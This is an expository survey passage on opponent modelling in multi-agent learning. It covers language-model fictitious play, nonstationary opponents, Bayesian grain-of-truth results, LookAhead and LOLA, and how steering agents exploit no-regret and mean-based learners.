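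Some opponents could be adaptive, but for the main comparisons Cao and colleagues built the graph over five warm-up episodes and then froze it. The agent could respond to new events within an episode but treated the opponent's way of making decisions as fixed. In a separate test where the graph kept being updated, the agent's forecasts improved over successive episodes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's arrows are inferred from observed behaviour and may not match how the opponent decides.

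*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies fictitious play to whole policies written in ordinary language. A language model writes a first policy for each player. In every round, it summarises each player's past policies, then writes each player a new policy that is a best response to the summaries of the other players' policies. After four rounds, a summary of each player's policies becomes that player's final policy.

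In 13 games and negotiations, these policies scored an average of 0.533 against policies from competing methods, barely ahead of the 0.527 for a method that reasons explicitly about the other players. The gap was larger when an attacker had ten rounds to find weaknesses in a frozen policy, with worst scores averaging 0.421 for these policies and 0.369 for that method.

Responding only to the latest policies lowered the two scores to 0.491 and 0.374. The exception was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the latest-only version did far better because it quickly settled on permanent defection, which an opponent cannot exploit.

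Each best response treats the other players' average policy as fixed, even though those players write new policies in the next round. The final policy does not adapt during play. A written summary is not a true average of probabilities, so the convergence results for ordinary fictitious play do not automatically apply. Shen and colleagues leave the written version's convergence rate to future work.

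*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* applies a similar idea to live negotiation, where a buyer and a seller bargain over a price in repeated episodes. Giving a language model only the record of earlier episodes was not enough to improve its results. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for 20 episodes, their results mostly stayed flat.

In the new method, the agent generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. A second language model plays the part of the opponent, based on the record, and the agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft. It then sends the message with the best simulated result. In tests with three other families of language model, covering two games and both positions in each, the method gave the largest improvement in 11 of 12 cases, though some of the margins were small.

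Forecasting errors can add up in these simulations. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the error in a simulated result is at most the sum of the forecast errors over the opponent's turns. With five turns and an error of 0.1 at each, the result could be wrong by as much as 0.5.

The simulated opponent replies to each draft, so the agent plans how its messages will influence the opponent's next moves. Unlike the shapers that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained, the agent does not plan how those messages will change the opponent's behaviour in later episodes. The method models the opponent's average past behaviour and treats it as stationary, although the real opponents in these tests kept a full record and adapted from one episode to the next. It still outperformed the other methods against these opponents, including those designed specifically to learn from experience.

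## What happens when the predicted agents are also learning

Most of the predictors described so far treat their opponent's policy as stationary. If the opponent is learning too, its policy keeps changing and an agent's data about it goes out of date. Researchers call this problem nonstationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) says it distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning, where an agent only has to find one fixed policy that works.

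Learning agents cause each other's policies to change. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one agent plays paper too often, the other learns to play scissors. The first agent then has a reason to switch to rock, and once it does, the second agent's record of the first agent's moves describes a policy that the first has abandoned. This cycle can continue forever, as it does in Shapley's game.

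Learned payoffs become outdated in the same way. Suppose an agent in matching pennies learned that heads was worth 0.2 points a round while its opponent was showing heads 60% of the time. If the opponent drops to 40%, the true value becomes −0.2, but a deep reinforcement learner that trains repeatedly on stored experience will keep learning the old value.

One correction is to reweight the stored rounds. Weighting rounds in which the opponent showed heads by 0.4/0.6, and rounds in which it showed tails by 0.6/0.4, brings the average to the correct −0.2. Papoudakis and colleagues report that a similar correction considerably improved results in a task from the video game *StarCraft*. But the agent needs access to its opponent's old and new probabilities, which is realistic when one designer trains all the agents together but much less so when the opponent is unfamiliar.

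### How quickly to forget

Suppose an opponent shows heads for 100 rounds and then switches permanently to tails. An agent that tries to match the opponent and counts every round equally needs another 100 rounds before it has seen tails as often as heads. It loses a point in each of those rounds, which cancels everything it won before the switch.

The agent can recover much faster by discounting old data. After each round, it multiplies its existing counts by 0.9 and then adds the new observation. The 100 heads then add up to a count of almost exactly 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on approaches 10. After n tails, the heads count has fallen to 10 × 0.9ⁿ and the tails count has risen to 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The tails count becomes larger once 0.9ⁿ drops below one half, which happens at n = 7, so the agent loses 7 points instead of 100.

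Discounting makes the estimate noisier. However long the game lasts, the discounted estimate is only about as precise as a plain average over 19 rounds. Against a stationary opponent that shows heads 60% of the time, the agent's estimate will be below one half in nearly one round in five, and it will wrongly play tails. It wins about 0.125 points a round on average, compared with 0.2 for always playing heads. After 100 rounds, a plain count points to the wrong side only about 2% of the time, and it becomes more accurate with more rounds.

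A discount of 0.99 is a compromise. The agent then needs 49 rounds to notice the switch, and its estimate eventually becomes as precise as an average over 199 rounds. The best discount depends on how fast the opponent is changing, which the agent usually doesn't know.

### Bayesian players who learn to predict each other

A more ambitious approach predicts how the opponent learns. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who hold beliefs about their opponents' strategies for an entire repeated game. Such a strategy specifies what the opponent will do after every possible history of play. A learning rule does too, so a single fixed strategy can describe an opponent whose behaviour never stops changing.

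Kalai and Lehrer showed that Bayesian players come to predict each other accurately if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. It is enough for each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small.

To see why a small probability is enough, suppose the opponent's true strategy never randomises and the player initially gives it a probability of 1/1,000. The product of the probabilities the player forecast for each of the opponent's actual moves equals the probability of the whole sequence under the player's initial beliefs. This product can never fall below 1/1,000, because the true strategy started with that probability and predicts every move with certainty. Each time the player gives the actual move a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves.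 Ten halvings would take it below 1/1,000, so the player can make at most nine such forecasts, even in an infinite game.

If the players also choose best responses to their beliefs, play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But these players consider how their actions will affect opponents' reactions, including what a learning opponent learns. An agent that cares about later rounds but ignores its influence on them when planning doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

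The players also learn to predict only what actually happens, so they can still be wrong about how others would respond to actions they haven't tried, as in the earlier tit-for-tat example.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

No forecasting rule, whether a plain count, a discounted count or a more sophisticated method, works against every opponent. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that for any rule there is a strategy that does the opposite. The strategy shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. The forecast probability is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

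A player's beliefs therefore have to leave some strategies out, and the opponent's actual strategy may be one of them. Nachbar illustrates this with two players of matching pennies who each assign positive probability to only three strategies for the other: always showing heads, always showing tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. Each player's optimal strategy is then to guess in the first round and afterwards assume that the opponent will keep repeating its first choice.

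Suppose both players show heads in the first round. The matching player expects more heads and keeps showing heads. Its opponent also expects more heads, so it switches to tails and stays there. From the second round on, the matching player loses every time. Because it has now seen both heads and tails, the only explanation it has left is that its opponent is tossing a fair coin. It will remain certain of this even after a thousand tails in a row, so it has no reason to switch.

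Adding more strategies to the players' beliefs doesn't solve the problem. For any matching pennies strategy that never randomises, another strategy can win every round by working out the first one's next move and choosing the winning reply. The second strategy is a small variation on the first, so a broad-minded player who considers one possible should consider the other possible too. If that player could learn to predict the second strategy, the first couldn't be a best response, because it would keep losing to the second even after the player had learned to predict it. The same reasoning rules out every non-randomising strategy in the set. It also rules out the randomising ones, because a random mixture is a best response only if the strategies it mixes are also best responses.

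In a wide class of games, including rock-paper-scissors and battle of the sexes, the best response always lies outside the set of strategies that the players can learn to predict. Nachbar proved this for sets that treat players and actions evenly and include trivial variations, and later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). The result shows that being open to many possible strategies is not enough to guarantee success, but it does not show that prediction usually fails.

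Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether less even-handed beliefs could work. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that they can't when players don't know each other's exact payoffs. In its version of matching pennies, every payoff differs from 1 or −1 by a small random amount. These amounts stay the same throughout the game, and each player knows only its own.

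Suppose the matching player gets 1.03 for matching on heads and its other payoffs are unchanged. It is indifferent between heads and tails only if it forecasts that its opponent will play heads with probability 2/4.03, or about 0.4963. Its forecast comes from its initial beliefs and the record of play, neither of which depends on the random part of its payoffs, so the chance that the forecast equals that number exactly is zero. If the player looks only one round ahead, it will therefore choose either heads or tails with certainty.

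An opponent that predicts this choice will always show the coin that beats it. But then the first player must have forecast the opponent's move wrongly, or it would have chosen the other coin. So in every round, at least one of the two makes a bad forecast.

Foster and Young extended the argument to players with any degree of patience and any learning rule. They considered zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomise over all their actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player's average squared forecasting error never shrinks to zero, and play doesn't approach an equilibrium. An outside observer might still see average frequencies close to equilibrium, as in fictitious play.

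Theorists have since found a set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proposed the construction, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended it. The set contains every strategy that a computer could follow, along with best responses to beliefs about the set itself. The strategies are programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

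This construction avoids Nachbar's argument because some of its randomising strategies have no non-randomising counterpart in the set. It avoids Foster and Young's because payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach an equilibrium in known repeated games. A computer can approximate the strategies more and more closely, but it can't calculate how close it is at any point. The result shows that mutual prediction is possible in principle, but doesn't provide a practical way to achieve it.

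### Detecting a switch and recognising known opponents

Practical methods make narrower assumptions about how opponents change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish smooth changes from abrupt ones. Discounting old data works well when an opponent changes smoothly, because its recent behaviour is a good guide to what it will do next. If the opponent changes abruptly, an agent can do better by trying to detect when the change happened.

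In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players keep a hypothesis about their opponent's strategy, test it frequently against recent actions, and adopt a new one when it fails. Large changes are easy to detect this way. After 100 heads, an agent might predict heads with 99% probability. Two tails in a row would then have a one-in-10,000 chance, so the agent could discard its old record after two rounds, while the discounting agent needed seven.

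Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Suppose the opponent goes from showing heads 60% of the time to 40%, and the agent knows that these are the only two possibilities. It needs to see 17 more tails than heads before the data are about 1,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, which takes 85 rounds on average. A less demanding test would react sooner but would more often throw away good data about an opponent that hadn't changed. An opponent that learns in many small steps may never produce a clear break.

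Type-based reasoning, with a library of known opponents, needs less data, but an agent that assumes opponents never switch types will adapt slowly when one does, even if it records the evidence correctly. Suppose the library contains the two earlier types, which show heads 80% and 30% of the time. After 100 typical rounds against the first type, the odds favour that type by about 10²³ to 1. If the opponent then switches to the second type, the agent needs about 92 more rounds to bring the odds back to even.

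The agent can fix this by allowing for a 1% chance that the opponent switches type in every round. The odds going into a round then never exceed 99 to 1, and the agent typically recognises the new type within ten rounds. It still has trouble if the opponent switches to something that isn't in the library.

Meta-learning is a more flexible alternative. Designers train a network on many changing opponents so it can adapt to a new one after only a few updates. Papoudakis and colleagues note that ordinary deep reinforcement learning adapts too slowly when it only reacts to each change. Like ToMnet, such a network works only if new opponents resemble those it trained on.

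All these methods can fail if the agent's own behaviour causes the switch. Assuming a 1% chance of a switch per round treats switches as independent of what the agent does. If the opponent instead changes policy whenever the agent starts to exploit it, the opponent will switch again each time the agent identifies the new policy and begins to exploit it.

### Hedging between the model and an equilibrium

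An agent can also limit its losses in case its model is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed the restricted Nash response, in which the agent plays an equilibrium strategy for a modified game. In that game, the opponent must follow the agent's model with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. When p is 1, the agent's strategy is a best response to the model, and when p is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy for the original game.

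In matching pennies, suppose the model predicts heads 60% of the time. If p is below 5/6, the free part of the opponent's play can include enough tails to bring the overall share of heads down to one half. The agent's restricted Nash response is then to toss a fair coin, so an agent that is only 80% confident in the model should ignore it. If p is above 5/6, heads remains more likely than tails even if the free part is all tails, and the agent should always play heads.

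Larger games allow more gradual compromises between exploiting the model and being hard to exploit. Johanson and colleagues proved that, among all policies that are no easier to exploit, a restricted Nash response earns the most against the model. In poker, they found that giving up a little profit against the model made the agent much harder to exploit.

They tested this in two-player Limit Texas Hold'em, with eight programs as opponents. For seven of them, they built a model from about 5 million hands and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response. They chose p so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the restricted version. These are the results for four of the modelled programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A60 and A80 were failed experiments with serious weaknesses, while the two PsOpti programs were much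 stronger:

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted Nash: against that program | Restricted Nash: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PsOpti4** | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| **PsOpti6** | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| **A60** | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| **A80** | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

The best responses won heavily against the programs they were designed for but lost on average across the whole group. A60 was so weak that a near-equilibrium policy beat it by 93, yet every best response designed for a different program lost to it. The restricted versions won less against their targets but won on average across the group. A near-equilibrium policy that used no opponent model averaged 56, so the restricted versions gained mainly against the programs they had modelled.

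Two of the other programs differed only in how long the same training algorithm had run, so they resembled one learner at two stages of training. Against one of them, the best response to it won 106, while a best response to the other program won only 75, about 30% less. With restricted Nash responses, the drop was from 111 to 105. Hedging therefore protected the agent well against the kind of small change further learning might produce.

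The method needs a lot of data. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, relying more on the model made the agent both easier to exploit and less successful against the real opponent. A single value of p applies the same confidence in the model to every situation, including those in which the agent has never seen the opponent act.

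Johanson and Bowling therefore gave each situation its own level of confidence. In one version, the confidence is a chosen maximum multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation. If the maximum is 1, the confidence is 0% with no observations, 50% after one and 90% after nine. A similar rule, which raised confidence steadily over the first ten observations, gave useful results with any amount of data, although the gain was very small with 100 or 1,000 games.

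These rules account for how much data the agent has, but not how old it is. A thousand observations of a policy that the opponent has since abandoned would still produce nearly full confidence. Against a learning opponent, the agent would also need to discount old observations. Hedging also depends on the game being zero-sum, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. In a coordination game, an agent can follow its part of one equilibrium and still score nothing because its partner is following another.

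### Forecasting the opponent's next update

With the fixes described so far, an agent adapts only after it sees evidence that its opponent has changed. An agent that knows how its opponent learns can instead predict the next change and respond in advance. Zhang and Lesser proposed this in 2010 as policy prediction, and later researchers call the rule LookAhead. Of all these methods, it is the closest to planning to influence the opponent, and it differs from that by a single term in a derivative.

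Recall that a shaper maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next update and depends on θ₁. Let ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to θ₁ is

∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) + (∇₁Δθ₂) ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

If the update is small, this is approximately

∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂) ∇₂V₁

with everything measured at the current policies. The parts are:

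- **∇₁V₁**, the direction that improves agent 1's reward against the opponent's current policy. A naive learner uses only this.
- **(∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂**, the anticipation term. It corrects that direction for where the opponent is about to move.
- **(∇₁Δθ₂) ∇₂V₁**, the steering term. It multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on the opponent's update by what agent 1 gains from that effect.

LookAhead uses the ordinary gradient and the anticipation term. It calculates the other agent's predicted update, Δθ₂, and then treats it as a constant, so the shaping term disappears. LOLA uses the ordinary gradient and the shaping term. Foerster and colleagues deliberately dropped the anticipation term to concentrate on shaping, and left the effect of including it to later work.

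In matching pennies, suppose the agent shows heads with probability 0.8, its opponent shows heads with probability 0.6, and the opponent's step size is 0.1. The first term is 0.4, so a naive learner would show heads more often. But the opponent's next update will lower its probability of heads to 0.48. The anticipation term is −0.48, which brings the LookAhead total to −0.08, so a LookAhead agent would show heads slightly less often.

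The steering term is also −0.48. The two terms are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game if the opponent follows the gradient of its own reward, because whatever raises one player's reward lowers the other's by the same amount. LookAhead and LOLA then give the same update direction, so nobody could tell from an agent's updates which one it was using.

Anticipation can also stabilise learning. With step sizes of 0.1, two naive learners in matching pennies move about 8% further from the equilibrium at each update, while two LookAhead learners move about 7% closer. Papoudakis and colleagues report that Zhang and Lesser proved convergence to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games.

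The two terms can pull in opposite directions when the players' interests partly overlap. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agent 1 copies its opponent's previous action with probability a and otherwise defects. The opponent cooperates with probability c in every round. With the payoffs used earlier, their average rewards per round are

V₁ = −2 − ac + 2c and V₂ = −2 − c + 2ac

The opponent's reward changes with c at the rate 2a − 1, so it learns to cooperate more whenever a is above one half. Let a be 0.6, c be 0.2 and the opponent's step size be 0.1. The opponent is then about to raise c to 0.22, and the terms for agent 1 are:

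| Learner | Current policy | Anticipation | Steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −0.20 | – | – | −0.20 |
| **LookAhead** | −0.20 | −0.02 | – | −0.22 |
| **LOLA** | −0.20 | – | +0.28 | +0.08 |
| **All three terms** | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.28 | +0.06 |

LookAhead correctly predicts that the opponent will cooperate more, and responds by copying it less. Copying a cooperative opponent means cooperating, which lowers agent 1's payoff by one point each time. Better prediction therefore makes LookAhead slightly less cooperative than a naive learner in this game. LOLA makes the same prediction about the opponent's next policy but copies more, because this makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent, so the opponent's next update moves further towards cooperation.

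LookAhead requires the agent to know or estimate the opponent's policy, rewards, learning rule and step size. It looks only one update ahead and assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so its forecast will be inaccurate if the opponent is also looking ahead.

A learner can vary how much weight it gives the steering term. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Letcher and others, Stable Opponent Shaping, that adjusts the balance between LookAhead and LOLA during learning. Letcher and others had found games in which LOLA fails to settle at a stable outcome. Their method has convergence guarantees and performed as well as LOLA or better, which suggests that a learner can benefit from steering its opponent while keeping some of the stability that comes from anticipating it.

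## How much a steering agent can gain from a predicting one

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at the end of the last section, LOLA steered its opponent towards cooperation. An agent can also steer another purely for its own gain. A predicting agent is easy to steer because it bases its forecasts on a record of actions that the steering agent chose.

### Matching pennies against a known rule

Suppose a fictitious player tries to match its opponent in matching pennies and starts with the weights used earlier, 1.5 on heads and 1 on tails. Its opponent knows the weights and the rule, so it can work out the player's choice before every round and show the other side. In round 1 the player shows heads and the opponent shows tails, which brings the weights to 1.5 and 2. The player therefore shows tails in round 2, and the opponent shows heads. The opponent keeps alternating, and the player loses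 every round.

The player's forecasts stay close to one half, which is exactly how often the opponent shows heads. Always showing heads would have broken even, so after 1,000 rounds the player is 1,000 points worse off than if it had stuck to one action. Researchers call this shortfall regret. If the opponent's action in round t is aₜ and the learner's is bₜ, the learner's regret after T rounds is

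max_b Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Fictitious play is not a no-regret method. In *Conditional Universal Consistency*, Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out that no deterministic rule is one, because an opponent can always work out the rule's next action. In an earlier paper, *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, they found that ordinary fictitious play does nearly as well as the best single action if it switches actions infrequently, but the alternating opponent makes it switch every round.

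### Smooth fictitious play

The remedy is to randomise. In smooth fictitious play, the player keeps the same counts but chooses action a with probability

exp(κu(a)) / Σ exp(κu(a′))

where u(a) is the average payoff that a would have earned against the opponent's past actions, and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The number κ controls how strongly the player favours the better action. At zero it chooses completely at random, and at very high values it behaves almost like an ordinary fictitious player. In matching pennies with κ = 10, a record of 51% heads leads it to show heads 60% of the time, and a record of 60% heads leads it to show heads 98% of the time.

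An opponent that knows the rule can still calculate these probabilities, but it can't predict the random draw. If it keeps choosing against the player's more likely action, the record stays near one half and so do the player's probabilities. With κ = 10 and the same starting weights, the opponent can expect to win about 28 points over 1,000 rounds, instead of 1,000. It could make the player more predictable by playing mostly heads for a while, but it would lose points meanwhile because the player would match it.

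Fudenberg and Levine proved that the player's average regret eventually stays below a limit against any opponent. With two actions, the limit is (ln 2)/κ, or about 0.07 points a round when κ is 10. The player loses very little by randomising against an opponent that isn't trying to exploit it. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the player wins about 0.193 points a round, compared with 0.2 for always showing heads. A higher κ reduces both the regret limit and the loss from randomising, but the guarantee then takes more rounds to apply.

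Low regret is a weak guarantee. Against an opponent that alternates between heads and tails, a player can have no regret and only break even, but a player who noticed the pattern would win every round. Fudenberg and Levine solve this by keeping separate counts for different circumstances, such as rounds that follow heads and rounds that follow tails.

Regret also takes the opponent's actions as given. An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat player has no regret, because cooperating would have earned less against the same sequence of actions. Yet it would earn more by cooperating, because the tit-for-tat player would then cooperate too. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge this and consider their guarantee best suited to players who meet anonymously and at random.

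### A predictor that forecasts well and still loses

The next game shows what a steering agent can gain from this blind spot. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, use it to explain the value of commitment. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

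The row player earns one point more from U than from D, whatever the column player does. The column player's best response to U is L, so the only Nash equilibrium is U and L, which gives the row player 2 points and the column player 1.

Now suppose the column player uses fictitious play. It plays R whenever D makes up more than half of the row player's past actions. A row player that knows this can proceed as follows:

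- In round 1 it plays D. If the column player opens with L, the row player earns 1.
- In round 2 it plays D again. The column player has seen only D, so it plays R, and the row player earns 3.
- From round 3 onwards it alternates between U and D, earning 4 and 3 by turns. D stays ahead in the record, so the column player never leaves R.

After 100 rounds the row player has 347 points and the column player has 50. Equilibrium play would have given them 200 and 100. The row player gives up a point whenever it plays D, but it gains two points in every round by keeping the column player at R.

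The column player's forecasts match how often the row player chooses each action, and it has almost no regret. The row player has played D 51 times, so always choosing R would have earned 51 points, only one more than the column player got. A predictor that looked for patterns would notice the alternation and switch to L whenever U was due. But the row player can prevent this by choosing at random each round, with a 51% chance of D. With no pattern to find, the column player's best response is R in every round, and the row player averages 3.49 points per round.

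As the probability of D falls towards one half, the row player's average payoff approaches 3.5. This is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a policy first and letting the column player best-respond. At exactly one half, the column player is indifferent between L and R, and the definition assumes that the column player picks the action the row player prefers.

### The Stackelberg value is within reach against any no-regret learner

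Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a steering agent can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The steering agent needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm. The result also requires that the learner have no weakly dominated actions, which are actions that some mixture of its other actions always does at least as well as.

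In the proof, the steering agent first adjusts its Stackelberg policy slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret. Because total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner can choose those other responses in only a vanishing share of rounds.

The size of the adjustment matters in a game of limited length. Suppose the column player's regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000. If the row player plays D 51% of the time, R is better than L by only 0.02 points a round, so the column player could play L in up to 50,000 rounds within that limit. The row player loses two points in each of those rounds, which lowers its guaranteed average from 3.49 to 3.39. If the row player plays D 55% of the time, the column player can play L in at most 10,000 rounds, and the row player's guaranteed average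 is 3.43.

Deng and colleagues also identified cases in which the steering agent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. One is a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. The learner earns nearly as much as its best single action would have, which by the minimax theorem is at least the learner's value of the game. In matching pennies that value is zero, so the steering agent's total winnings can't exceed the learner's regret. If the regret is 1,000 points after a million rounds, the steering agent can win at most 0.001 points a round on average.

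Within that limit, a steering agent can still gain from how the learner adjusts, and *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes two ways. The steering agent can collect points while the learner is still abandoning poor actions, and it can keep changing its play to exploit the learner's delayed reactions. The 28 points won from the smooth fictitious player came from delayed reactions.

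The Stackelberg value is also the most a steering agent can get when the learner has only two actions, as in the U and D game. When the learner has three or more, a steering agent can sometimes get much more than that value.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

The learners that allow this are mean-based, meaning they favour the action that would have had the highest total payoff so far. Let σᵢ be the total payoff that action i would have produced over all rounds so far. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays action i with probability at most γ whenever σᵢ is more than γT below the total of some other action. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as T grows. Several popular no-regret methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which uses the exponential formula of smooth fictitious play with totals instead of averages.

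Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the game below. The steering agent chooses the row, and its payoff comes first. The payoff of 0.1 stands in for a small positive number that depends on γ:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering agent's Stackelberg value is 0. It can gain only when the learner plays Right against Bottom. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the steering agent loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages 0 or less against every column.

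The steering agent can do better by changing its play halfway through. Suppose the learner always chooses the action with the highest total, with ties going in the steering agent's favour. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the steering agent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest:

| Rounds | Steering agent plays | Learner plays | Steering agent earns | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) |
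|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–500** | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| **501–550** | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| **551–1,000** | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

Mid is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but the learner never plays it because Mid's total still includes the 500 losses it would have had against Top. The steering agent averages 0.9 a round. Deng and colleagues show that the same plan brings the average close to 1 against any mean-based learner in a long enough game.

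The steering agent exploits the staleness described in the previous section. A learner that discounted its old totals by 1% a round would switch to Mid about 69 rounds after the steering agent changed its play.

The learner ends the game with no regret. It earned 0.1 in each of the first 500 rounds, lost 1 in each of the next 50, and earned nothing afterwards, for a total of 0. It would not have earned more by playing only Mid or only Right. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes a similar observation about this example and concludes that such learners are more "predictable" than exploitable. The learner would also have earned 0 in the Stackelberg outcome, so the steering agent's extra gain did not come from lowering the learner's payoff. But the learner missed the 450 points that Mid would have earned in the last 450 rounds. In the U and D game, by contrast, the predictor lost half its income.

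### The learner's totals as something to control

A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on its totals, so Deng and colleagues treat those totals as a state that the steering agent controls. With three actions, the state is a point in three-dimensional space. It starts at the origin, and each round of Top moves it by (0.1, −1, 0) and each round of Bottom by (−1, 1, 0). The learner plays the action with the highest total, so the space divides into one region for each action.

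The steering agent must plan a path through these regions. Its payoff in each round depends on its own action and on the region the point is in. In the example, the path runs deep into the Left region, returns across the boundary into the Right region, and stops just as it reaches the Mid region. The first half of the path earns nothing, but it moves the point far from the Mid region, and the steering agent needs that distance later.

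Only the differences between the totals affect the learner, which simplifies the search for a good path because a learner with N actions has a state with only N − 1 dimensions. It also simplifies the search that the steering agent can replace all its moves during a single stay in a region with one step, in which it plays their average as a constant mixture of actions. This takes the learner to the same point for the same reward. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan has at most N such steps or repeats a cycle of at most N steps, possibly scaled up each time, but they left open how to find it.

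Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller facing a mean-based buyer in repeated auctions can design the auctions to capture almost all the value that trade creates.

### Learners that cap the gain

Regret compares the learner with one action played throughout the game. Swap regret is stricter because it compares each action the learner played with the best alternative in the rounds where the learner played it. In the example, the learner's swap regret is 450, because changing Right to Mid whenever it played Right would have gained a point in each of 450 rounds.

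A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Deng and colleagues proved that a steering agent can't average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Across the rounds where the learner plays a given action, the steering agent's actions form some mixture. The learner's action must be nearly a best response to that mixture, or the learner's swap regret would be large. The Stackelberg value is the most the steering agent can earn from a mixture and a best response to it, so its average over those rounds can't exceed that value by more than a vanishing amount.

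A low-regret learner with two actions gets this protection automatically. Replacing one action with the other wherever it was played is the same as playing the other action in every round, so low regret implies low swap regret.

With more actions, the learner needs a different algorithm. Fudenberg and Levine's calibrated version of smooth fictitious play keeps a separate record of the opponent's behaviour for each action the learner takes. In the example above, the record for Right would soon contain almost nothing but Bottom, and the learner would move to Mid. The learner uses these records to choose its action, but which record applies depends on the action it chooses, so in every round it has to solve for action probabilities that are consistent with both.

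*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learner manipulable if some steering agent can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value in some game. No-swap-regret learners are not manipulable, but a steering agent can lead them to the Stackelberg outcome, so the column player in the U and D game would still end up with about 0.5 a round.

### When the steering agent doesn't know its target

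So far the steering agent has known the learner's payoffs. Without them, it doesn't know which of its own mixed strategies would lead to the response it wants. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the steering agent uses, some no-regret learner keeps the agent's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The steering agent fails because it can't learn the payoffs accurately enough from the learner's behaviour, even though it knows that only two sets of payoffs are possible.

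A steering agent can get around this if it knows something about how the learner updates. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent first explores to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a policy with a safety margin in case the estimate is slightly wrong. Suppose the column player in the U and D game always shifts towards the better response to the row player's latest mixture. The row player can try a mixture, see whether the column player shifts towards L or R, and halve the range of possible thresholds each time. Ten trials locate the threshold to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

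They give a second method for learners that have more than two actions and use a known update formula with known step sizes. The steering agent plays each of its actions repeatedly and works out the learner's payoffs from how the learner's action probabilities change. This reveals only how the payoffs of the learner's actions compare with each other, which is enough to predict its best responses. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers a steering agent that instead receives outside advice about the learner's algorithm.

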